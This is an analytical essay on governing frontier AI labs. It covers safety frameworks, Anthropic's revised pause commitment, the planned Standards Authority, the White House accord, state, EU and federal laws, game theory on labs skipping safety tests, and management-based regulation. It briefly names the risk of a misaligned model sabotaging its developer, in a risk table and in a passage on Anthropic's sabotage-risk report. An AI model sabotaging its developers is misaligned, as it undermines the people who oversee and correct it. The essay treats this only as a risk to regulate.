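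The standards are strong on these points. They require an organization to justify its criteria, check whether its safeguards work and keep improving the whole system. They also separate the managers accountable for risk from the body that oversees them. But they are abstract and slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

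In the virology case, a framework might commit Lab B to adding safeguards if its model scores 60%. A risk standard would require Lab B to explain why it chose 60%, how likely a model at that level is to help someone cause an outbreak, and how many people might die. Lab A needs the framework to know what Lab B will do, and the explanation to judge whether the 60% threshold is arbitrary.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two, explicitly link thresholds to risk, and include a fixed list of possible decisions after a test, such as proceeding, adding safeguards or stopping. This would make the frameworks easier to compare, but it would not supply the missing evidence about how test scores relate to real harm, and a lab could still fill in every section with guesses.

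### How agreement can lower standards

Rivals can easily agree on a common text by making it vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize". Outsiders would struggle to show that a lab had broken a commitment this loose, because it is hard to break.

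Anthropic's experience is a good argument for leaving labs some of this freedom in how they test models. In 2024 it found that a rule requiring full tests every three months led its teams to test often rather than well, and it lengthened the interval to six months. A rigid shared rule could have kept every lab on the three-month schedule. Freedom to decide whether to stop after a model fails a test is much harder to defend.

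Agreement can also lower standards when labs measure risk against one another. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a dangerous virus without AI, 10% with the best model already on the market and 11% with Lab B's new model. The new model adds nine percentage points compared with no AI but only one compared with the best existing model, so Lab B may conclude that releasing it makes little difference. If each later lab reasons the same way, the chance can keep rising without any release looking like a large step.

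Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could lead to "collective weakening of standards over time". Meta's thresholds depend on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could leave room to argue that a model adds nothing if another already gives the same help. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021, rules out that argument when a lab judges what its model can do, but the lab may still consider competitors when it decides which safeguards to require.

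Revisions can also make the frameworks less alike. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, on the grounds that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion in other ways, including limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old version's highest threshold, a model able to persuade almost anyone. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Anyone drafting a common standard then would have had to decide whether to include the risk, and leaving it out would have been the easier compromise.

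Weakening a rule can be a reasonable correction. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. Readers can judge that argument because Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes and the reasons for them (Anthropic, 2026). Stelling and colleagues note that without such a log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is adapting its framework or backing away from it. A shared standard could require every lab to keep one, which would take little effort.

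### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most important revision so far was Anthropic's. Its original policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of model ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, regardless of what other labs did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

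On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will grade itself against its public goals for better safeguards, but these are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It added that it was dropping fixed lists of future safeguards partly because they had proved too rigid.

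The argument has some force. A pause by one lab does little good if a less careful competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Outsiders are also better off knowing in advance that a company would abandon a promise under pressure, because otherwise the promise gives them false assurance.

The warning from Stelling and colleagues, published two months before the revision, applies to this reasoning. If every lab may carry on because the others will, each can use the others' carelessness to excuse its own. Anthropic's argument also leaves out a benefit of an unconditional promise. Rivals can slow down with less fear of being overtaken if they believe the promise. Once the promise depends on rivals' conduct, Anthropic and its rivals each have to wait for proof of the other's restraint.

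The timing is also suspicious. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. In Anthropic's favor, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its new model even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

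The new policy offers some protection against a slide in standards. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of competitors' models. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse, but they don't prevent it from going ahead.

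Anthropic also remains free to pause, as it did in November 2026 when it delayed its next model by six weeks. Its defenders can cite the delay as evidence that it will act without a binding promise. Critics can answer that if the company could wait six weeks, it could have kept at least a limited commitment. Either way, the policy now gives outsiders less assurance, because Lab A must consider what Anthropic believes about its competitors, when under the old version it only had to ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards it had promised.

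Some conditional promises to delay remain. They apply to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

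Under the second promise, agreement could raise standards, because each lab that proved its safety would add to the pressure on Anthropic to match it. But one secretive competitor can keep the promise's condition from being met. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. Common tests and records could provide some of that information if the labs trusted them. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

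## Who is writing common rules, and what would make rivals keep them?

In the autumn of 2026, frontier labs made two attempts at common rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body of their own, and six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Neither attempt had a known penalty for breaking the rules. The EU, California and New York already had laws with penalties, but the two state laws mostly require a lab to follow procedures it wrote itself.

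### The planned Standards Authority

The labs already had an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in 2023, after the Biden administration had secured voluntary safety promises from AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks but does not inspect or punish its members.

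In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry writes its own rules and inspects and disciplines its members.

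The three labs first wanted the federal government to oversee the new body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*) attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. The labs tentatively named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

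李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
- specifying how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The third task would help Lab A most. Lab B may have promised to "test for biological risks", and the Authority could specify that this means running the harder format of the virology test with the safety filters off. Labs that now have only similar promises would then have a common procedure.

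As of late September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was considering Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, among others for the top posts, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a scientific adviser, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Nobody had said what the Authority could do to a lab that broke its rules.

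FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The Authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor, so a lab that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models.

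### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its terms in detail. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

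1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep the model from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
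4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later.

With these layers, the companies share a structure but not a procedure. In the third layer, Lab B decides what it intends, so the auditor, like an ISO/IEC certifier, would check whether Lab B keeps to its own limits, not whether those limits are adequate.

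The accord could still improve practice at some companies. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero on internal audit, a gap the second and third layers would begin to fill. The gain would be smaller at the leading labs. Deutscher notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the signatories already followed several of the practices.

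According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support for it. Both executives had resisted a new regulator before shaping this voluntary alternative. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the same White House lunch, but neither company signed the accord.

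Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

### Dates for hiring auditors

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The next day, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the task force had set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors.

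The White House statement confirms the date but presents it as one the companies agreed to. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the main passages. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

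The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have the standards they are supposed to audit against. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that audits have no set completion date, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive its first findings in the summer and still meet every deadline.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. That choice suggests the Standards Authority was not yet ready to do this in December. It also gives the Forum a new role, although three of the accord's signatories, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, were not among its founders.

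### The argument over self-regulation

The strongest point in the accord's favor is how quickly rivals agreed to it. Zuckerberg raised the idea at a state dinner in late September, and within about a week six rivals had signed, including companies that had fought the earlier plan. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the whole industry could accept it. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said other questions about governing frontier AI were still unanswered.

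Critics object to letting companies write the rules at all. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits, because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also wanted legal liability and changes to the competition that leads labs to take risks borne by the public.

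They also have reason to worry that a weak promise will take the place of a strong law. So far, the promise hasn't stopped legislators from proposing laws. Within ten weeks of the signing, members of Congress had put forward two bills that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest and most comprehensive yet.

### A lab's own procedure, or everyone's

A law can require each lab to follow the procedure it has published, or it can prescribe the same procedure for every lab. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, mainly does the first. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the framework or lies about it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires developers to write and publish a safety protocol.

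*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, and assess and reduce risks. The more demanding state bills failed, and those that became law matched what the industry was already doing.

Legislators in California and New York included mandatory third-party evaluation in their bills but removed it before the governors signed them. Developers in those states need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois has since approved a bill, SB 315, that requires third-party evaluation.

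Laws of this kind can penalize clear promises. Suppose Lab A commits in its framework not to release any model that scores 60% or higher on the virology test, while Lab B writes only that it "may consider" delaying such a model. If both release a model that scores 61%, only Lab A has broken the law, although both did the same thing. Lab A then has a reason to adopt Lab B's vaguer wording.

There is still a good case for laws that enforce the promises labs publish. A lab can correct its own framework in weeks, as Anthropic has done. If a legislature had written the single-answer virology format into law in 2025, every lab would have had to use the test that hid o3's progress. A law that enforces published promises also gives Lab A a reason to believe what Lab B has published, which a company blog post does not.

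Even these laws contain some common rules. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, regardless of their own protocols. California and the EU vary the deadline with the severity of the incident.

The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter goes further towards a common procedure. It specifies details such as the 20 working days for outside testers, though each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are mandatory, so Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, must show in some other way that it meets them. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

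| | Whose procedure? | Who checks? | What happens after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | A common one, not yet written | Certified auditors, perhaps also the Authority | Undecided |
| White House accord | The lab's own, within a common structure | The lab's auditor and board | No announced penalty |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Mostly the lab's own | State authorities | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
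| EU AI Act and its code | Common steps, with the lab's own risk criteria | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies accept some duties more easily as promises than as laws. A proposed "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely, was among the most controversial parts of an earlier California bill, and CSIS finds it in none of the newer bills. But in November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms when they signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety. The French group CeSIA objected that the pledge lacked enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that signs a pledge can decide for itself what counts as a shutdown mechanism, a question that a court would settle under a law.

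### The bills before Congress

US federal oversight was still largely voluntary in 2026. An executive order in June let companies give the government early access to their models, and CAISI has agreements to test models from five developers before release. Three bills would replace this with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

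The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill whose duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, increased with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it remains closest to the state laws.

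Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the checking under both bills.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would impose the most extensive common procedure. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The government would set the safety standards and could limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Frontier labs would release several generations of models in that time.

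Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic has said that it cannot hold itself to strict rules while its rivals are free of them. That is a reason to ask for a strict law, so a weak draft is hard to reconcile with that argument.

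### When skipping a test pays

Suppose Lab A and Lab B have agreed to run a long safety test before each release, and each could secretly skip it. The invented numbers below show how much each lab values the result.

| | Lab B complies | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A complies** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If Lab B complies, Lab A gets 4 by skipping and only 3 by complying. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by complying. Lab A therefore does better by skipping whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

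Now suppose a lab that skips has a probability *p* of being caught and receiving a penalty *F*, which lowers its expected payoff by *pF*. Against a rival that complies, skipping now yields 4 − *pF*, compared with 3 for complying, so complying is better once *pF* is greater than 1. The same condition holds against a rival that skips. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. If the rival complies, skipping yields an expected 3.5 at a 10% chance of detection, so the lab will skip, but only 2.5 at 30%, so complying is better.

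Under this condition, some existing penalties are weak. If releasing a model early were worth an extra $100 million to a lab, a single California fine of at most $1 million would not deter it, even if detection were certain. A European fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion could reach $1.5 billion, and if the Commission imposed the maximum, a 7% chance of detection would be enough to deter the lab. Lost customers and lawsuits add to the penalty in both places.

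The White House accord only raises the chance that somebody notices a skipped test. It does this through an outside auditor, who reports to the company's own board. If the board keeps the finding private, the company faces almost no penalty, so even a high chance of detection does little to deter it. Publishing the auditors' findings would help more than hiring a second auditor.

Rivals can also punish each other. Suppose the two labs play this game with every new model, and both skip from then on if either catches the other skipping. A lab that values the next round at 90% of the current one will comply if the chance of detection is above about 6%, even without a fine. If it values the next round at 50%, the chance must be above 50%. Labs that expect the race to end within a year or two, with a lasting prize for the winner, are closer to the second case, so the threat of losing future cooperation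 is weakest when the stakes are highest.

Supporters of self-regulation can reply that these payoffs overstate the gain from skipping. Releasing a dangerous model could ruin a lab, and many of its staff care about safety for its own sake. If a lab's payoff for skipping while its rival complied were only 2, each lab would comply as long as it expected the other to. Good records and outside auditors might then be enough, because the labs would need reassurance about each other's compliance rather than punishment.

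It is hard to tell from public statements which game the labs are in. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported it, according to The Straits Times. But labs in either game would prefer that everyone comply, so they would all voice support even if each planned not to comply. It is safer to design rules for the harsher game, since auditors and penalties do little harm if the labs turn out to be trustworthy.

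A voluntary body also cannot fine a member more than membership is worth, because the member would leave instead of paying. If belonging to the Standards Authority is worth 2 to a lab and skipping a test gains it 1, the body must catch more than half of all violations to deter the lab, however large a fine its rules allow. Governments or large customers could make membership more valuable by refusing to buy models from labs outside the body.

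### A waiting period set by law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that every American frontier lab that builds a model much stronger than its predecessor be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The requirement is part of a proposed law that would also put evaluators inside the labs.

The gate applies when a lab's own researchers start using a model, whereas most release rules apply when customers get it. Everyone can see a release to customers, but a competitor has almost no way of observing when internal use begins. Without inspectors inside the company, *p* would be close to zero, so the wait depends heavily on Amodei's proposal for resident evaluators.

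A law requiring every lab to wait 90 days would help with the competitive problem. A lab that waited on its own could lose most of its lead, which is rarely longer than a few months. If all the labs have to wait, their order need not change, though the leader would lose some of its advantage over anyone the law doesn't apply to.

A lab could comply with the 90-day wait by leaving the model on a server and learning nothing about it. For the wait to be useful, the law would have to state what the lab and the evaluators must do during it, and what they would have to find before the lab could go on. The law would also need a test for "much stronger", or labs would describe each new model as a modest improvement.

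### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A common format for reporting virology scores is unlikely to cause legal trouble, because it helps customers compare products. An agreement not to release new models before March is much riskier, because courts are hostile to competitors who jointly hold back their products.

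A good motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense and said it was up to Congress to decide whether competition is good for safety.

This gives labs another reason to want a law. If Congress orders every lab to wait 60 days, the labs don't need an agreement with one another. The government supervision that the three labs first sought for their standards body would probably have offered some protection too. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is helping to lead the task force behind the White House accord. That makes a federal case against the signatories less likely, but it doesn't give them immunity, and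 state governments and private companies can also sue.

Smaller developers fear having to follow rules written by their largest competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere has an interest in the matter. Its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, so a strict common standard would require the company to change the most.

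The worry is still reasonable, because a testing program that costs $20 million is a minor expense for Google and could be more than a small company can afford. Standards bodies have also served incumbents before. Steel producers once packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic electrical conduit, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust liability. A fair AI body would need to give smaller developers votes and a way to appeal, and it could adjust duties to a developer's size, as the original FRONTIER Act did.

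Anyone can download an open-weight model, so after release its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or add safeguards to every copy. A rule that required any of these would amount to a ban on open weights. A drafter who cared only about safety might still choose such a rule for the most dangerous models, but so might a company that sells access to closed models, and it would be hard to tell their motives apart.

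The Standards Authority's founders expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, unless their models reached the Authority's thresholds. 李 reports worries that these developers would also have little say in writing the standards. They would then be exempt at first, but would later have to follow rules they had little say in.

### Labs that never join

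Each lab that stays outside an agreement adds to the competitive disadvantage of those inside. In the game above, a lab that runs the test gets nothing if its rival skips it. A penalty can stop a member from skipping the test, but it cannot make membership attractive if outsiders take the market. Members of a voluntary body also gain more by leaving as its rules become stricter.

Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not join the White House accord. Meta signed the accord but declined to sign the European code, and it was not expected in the Standards Authority's first round. Lab A therefore has to check which safety agreements a company has joined and what each one requires.

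Laws bind even companies that would never volunteer, as long as they do business where the laws apply. Meta cannot avoid the AI Act in Europe by refusing to sign the code. A Chinese developer that offers its model there is also covered by the Act, but an American waiting period would not slow its work in Beijing. If that developer is three months behind the American labs, a 90-day wait could erase their lead. Supporters of such a wait would have to argue either that it makes American models safe enough to justify the loss, or that other governments will adopt the same rule. According to Stan, the EU and 21 countries asked in September for international supervision of the most advanced AI, but their request does not oblige any of their labs to wait.

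## When does it make sense to regulate procedures rather than results?

California's SB 53 and the White House accord both commit labs to planning, checking and keeping records, but neither sets a safety level that models must reach. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced the same choice between regulating how firms work and regulating the results. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) explains when each approach makes sense. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage at which the government intervenes.

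| Stage | Type of rule | In a meat plant | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Management-based | Study how meat could become contaminated and write a plan to prevent it | Write a framework for finding and reducing severe risks |
| Action | Technology-based | Keep meat below a set temperature | Give outside testers at least 20 working days |
| Output | Performance-based | Keep Salmonella below a set level | Do not release a model that scores 60% or more on a virology test |

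Technology-based and management-based rules are both process standards. Under a technology-based rule the regulator chooses the steps, while under a management-based rule the firm chooses them and has to justify its choice. Performance-based rules are outcome standards. The outcome that matters is the effect on society, such as illness or pollution, so a model's score on a virology test is only a proxy for it.

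### What each type of rule needs

A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. When it can, this kind of rule is usually the cheapest option, because each firm can find its own way to meet the limit. A technology-based rule works best when firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, because one instruction can suit them all.

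Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules when firms vary and the regulator cannot measure the output. These rules require each firm to study its own risks and act on what it finds, because the firm knows its operations better than any official.

Meat inspection met both conditions. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to ship before the results come back. Plants also differ too much for a single set of instructions. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Each plant lists what could contaminate its food and finds the points in production where it can control the danger. It then sets a limit for each point, checks that the limit is met, corrects any breach and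 keeps records.

The regulator also has to know roughly what good planning looks like and be able to penalize firms that plan badly. How much it must enforce depends on the firm's own interests. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan and *M* the firm's payoff from carrying it out, which the firm learns only by planning. Without a rule, the firm will plan if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

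If firms underestimate how much they would gain from planning, the government only needs to make them plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires factories to write a plan for using less of their toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow it. If safety costs a firm more than the firm gains from it, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common situation, the government must enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

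Requiring firms to fix problems without requiring them to look for problems can backfire. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will earn it $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 before its cost. Now add a 10% chance that the study will uncover a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm skips the study. A law that made labs fix every danger they found, but didn't make them search thoroughly, would give them the same reason to avoid searching.

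### Do frontier labs meet the conditions?

Frontier labs differ from one another much less than meat plants do. A US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to sewage works, whereas only twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. The leading labs train broadly similar models, and a model that helps a novice make a virus is equally dangerous whoever built it. If differences between firms were the only consideration, regulators could write fairly detailed common rules.

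A better argument for flexibility is that a fixed rule, such as one prescribing the single-answer virology format, can soon go out of date.

The output is also very hard to measure. Nobody can count the catastrophes a new model will cause, and the available substitutes are weak, as o3's two virology scores showed. Even with a perfect test, somebody would have to choose the limit on acceptable risk. Coglianese asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

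Labs have their own interest in safety, but enforcement is still necessary. Food companies want to avoid poisoning their customers, yet they underinvest in safety, partly because investigators struggle to trace an illness to one factory. Tracing a deliberate outbreak to one model could be just as hard if the culprit had also used textbooks and other chatbots.

The small number of labs makes oversight easier. Canada's regulators approve a fish processor's safety plan before the company uses it. American regulators have less money per plant and check plans only after they are in use. An AI regulator with a dozen companies to supervise could examine every plan in advance, if it could hire people able to judge them.

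### The argument for a leash

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule about how companies must build a system or what it must achieve. They argue that such rules suit AI badly because AI systems differ in design and use, change quickly and cause many kinds of harm. For example, a ban on using race as a variable may not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. The ban could even stop developers from checking for discrimination.

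They would instead require each company to keep its AI on a "leash", their term for management-based regulation. The company would document what its system is for and how it could fail or cause harm. It would test the system, train its staff, watch for problems after release and update its plan. The requirements would be stricter for riskier systems.

Procedures protect people only if someone supervises the system, so Coglianese and Crum put human oversight at the center of their proposal. A company's managers and engineers must supervise the system throughout its development and use. OpenAI's deadline for staff to answer top-priority alerts is one example. Regulators or independent auditors must then check that the supervision is real, because otherwise, Coglianese and Crum warn, companies may "go through the motions".

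An example from Coglianese and Crum shows how oversight can fail. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. The human driver who was there to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. But a rule that merely required a human overseer would have changed nothing, because the company already had one. A useful rule would also have to cover whether the overseer has the time, information and authority to step in, and whether anyone checks that they are paying attention.

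Much of the argument from variety concerns AI in general, including film recommendations and cancer screening. It is weaker for a dozen companies that build similar chatbots. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators can add fixed rules for specific problems, and Coglianese and Lazer suggest applying their two conditions to each part of a problem separately. The table applies the conditions to five risks, the first two of which Coglianese and Crum discuss.

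| Risk | Can a regulator measure the result? | Would one instruction suit every company? | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted car brakes fail | Yes, with an ordinary brake test | Not needed | Performance-based |
| A chatbot gives a user instructions for self-harm | Partly, with sample requests | Yes: give details of a crisis hotline | Technology-based |
| Someone steals model weights | Poorly, since a thief may leave no trace | For basic security | Technology-based, plus a plan |
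| A model helps a novice make a virus | Only with imperfect tests | Not for long | Management-based, plus tests |
| A misaligned model sabotages its developer | No agreed measure | No | Management-based |

### Four premises and their weak points

The case for management-based rules in the last two rows rests on four premises.

**The lab understands the danger better than the regulator does.** This is almost certainly true, but the lab may still understand very little, and requiring it to use its knowledge does not help much if it has little to use. Workers in a meat plant know which machine jams and which surface is hard to clean. No lab has comparable experience of AI-assisted outbreaks, and most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on looking for unknown risks.

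**Regulating procedures relies on the lab to use its knowledge to protect the public.** Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards that outsiders would miss, but those are also the hazards it can most easily leave out of its plan. If Lab B's engineers discover that a simple trick disables the model's safeguards, and fixing the problem would take two months, the regulator may never hear about it. Protection for whistleblowers and direct access to the lab's data make it riskier for the lab to hide such a discovery.

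**Regulating procedures makes more sense when an outsider can tell a good plan from a bad one.** In the early years of the HACCP food-safety rules, the USDA had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it regulated, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. The 47 were under 1% of all plants, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. But the inspectors' daily presence had not prevented plants from operating with incomplete plans.

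More detailed rules would help inspectors, who can hardly call any test inappropriate when a rule requires only "appropriate" tests. But a rule that lists every test denies the lab the freedom that justified a management-based rule in the first place. The US Food and Drug Administration compromises by pairing a general binding rule with a detailed optional guide. A company may depart from the guide if it can show scientifically that its own method is adequate.

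**Following the plan will reduce the danger.** This premise is about whether the plan is adequate, and sociologists of organizations have examined it more closely than the other premises.

### Ritual and decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt departments, policies and procedures because doing so makes them look legitimate, whether or not it improves their work. A company with a safety department seems responsible, which helps it attract money and avoid accusations of negligence.

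Appearances matter most when outsiders cannot easily judge what an organization produces. Meyer and Rowan give research and development units as an example. Close inspection could show that the official procedures don't fit the work, so these organizations keep the procedures separate from the work and let inspection become ceremonial. Boards, accreditors and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because that is easier than investigating.

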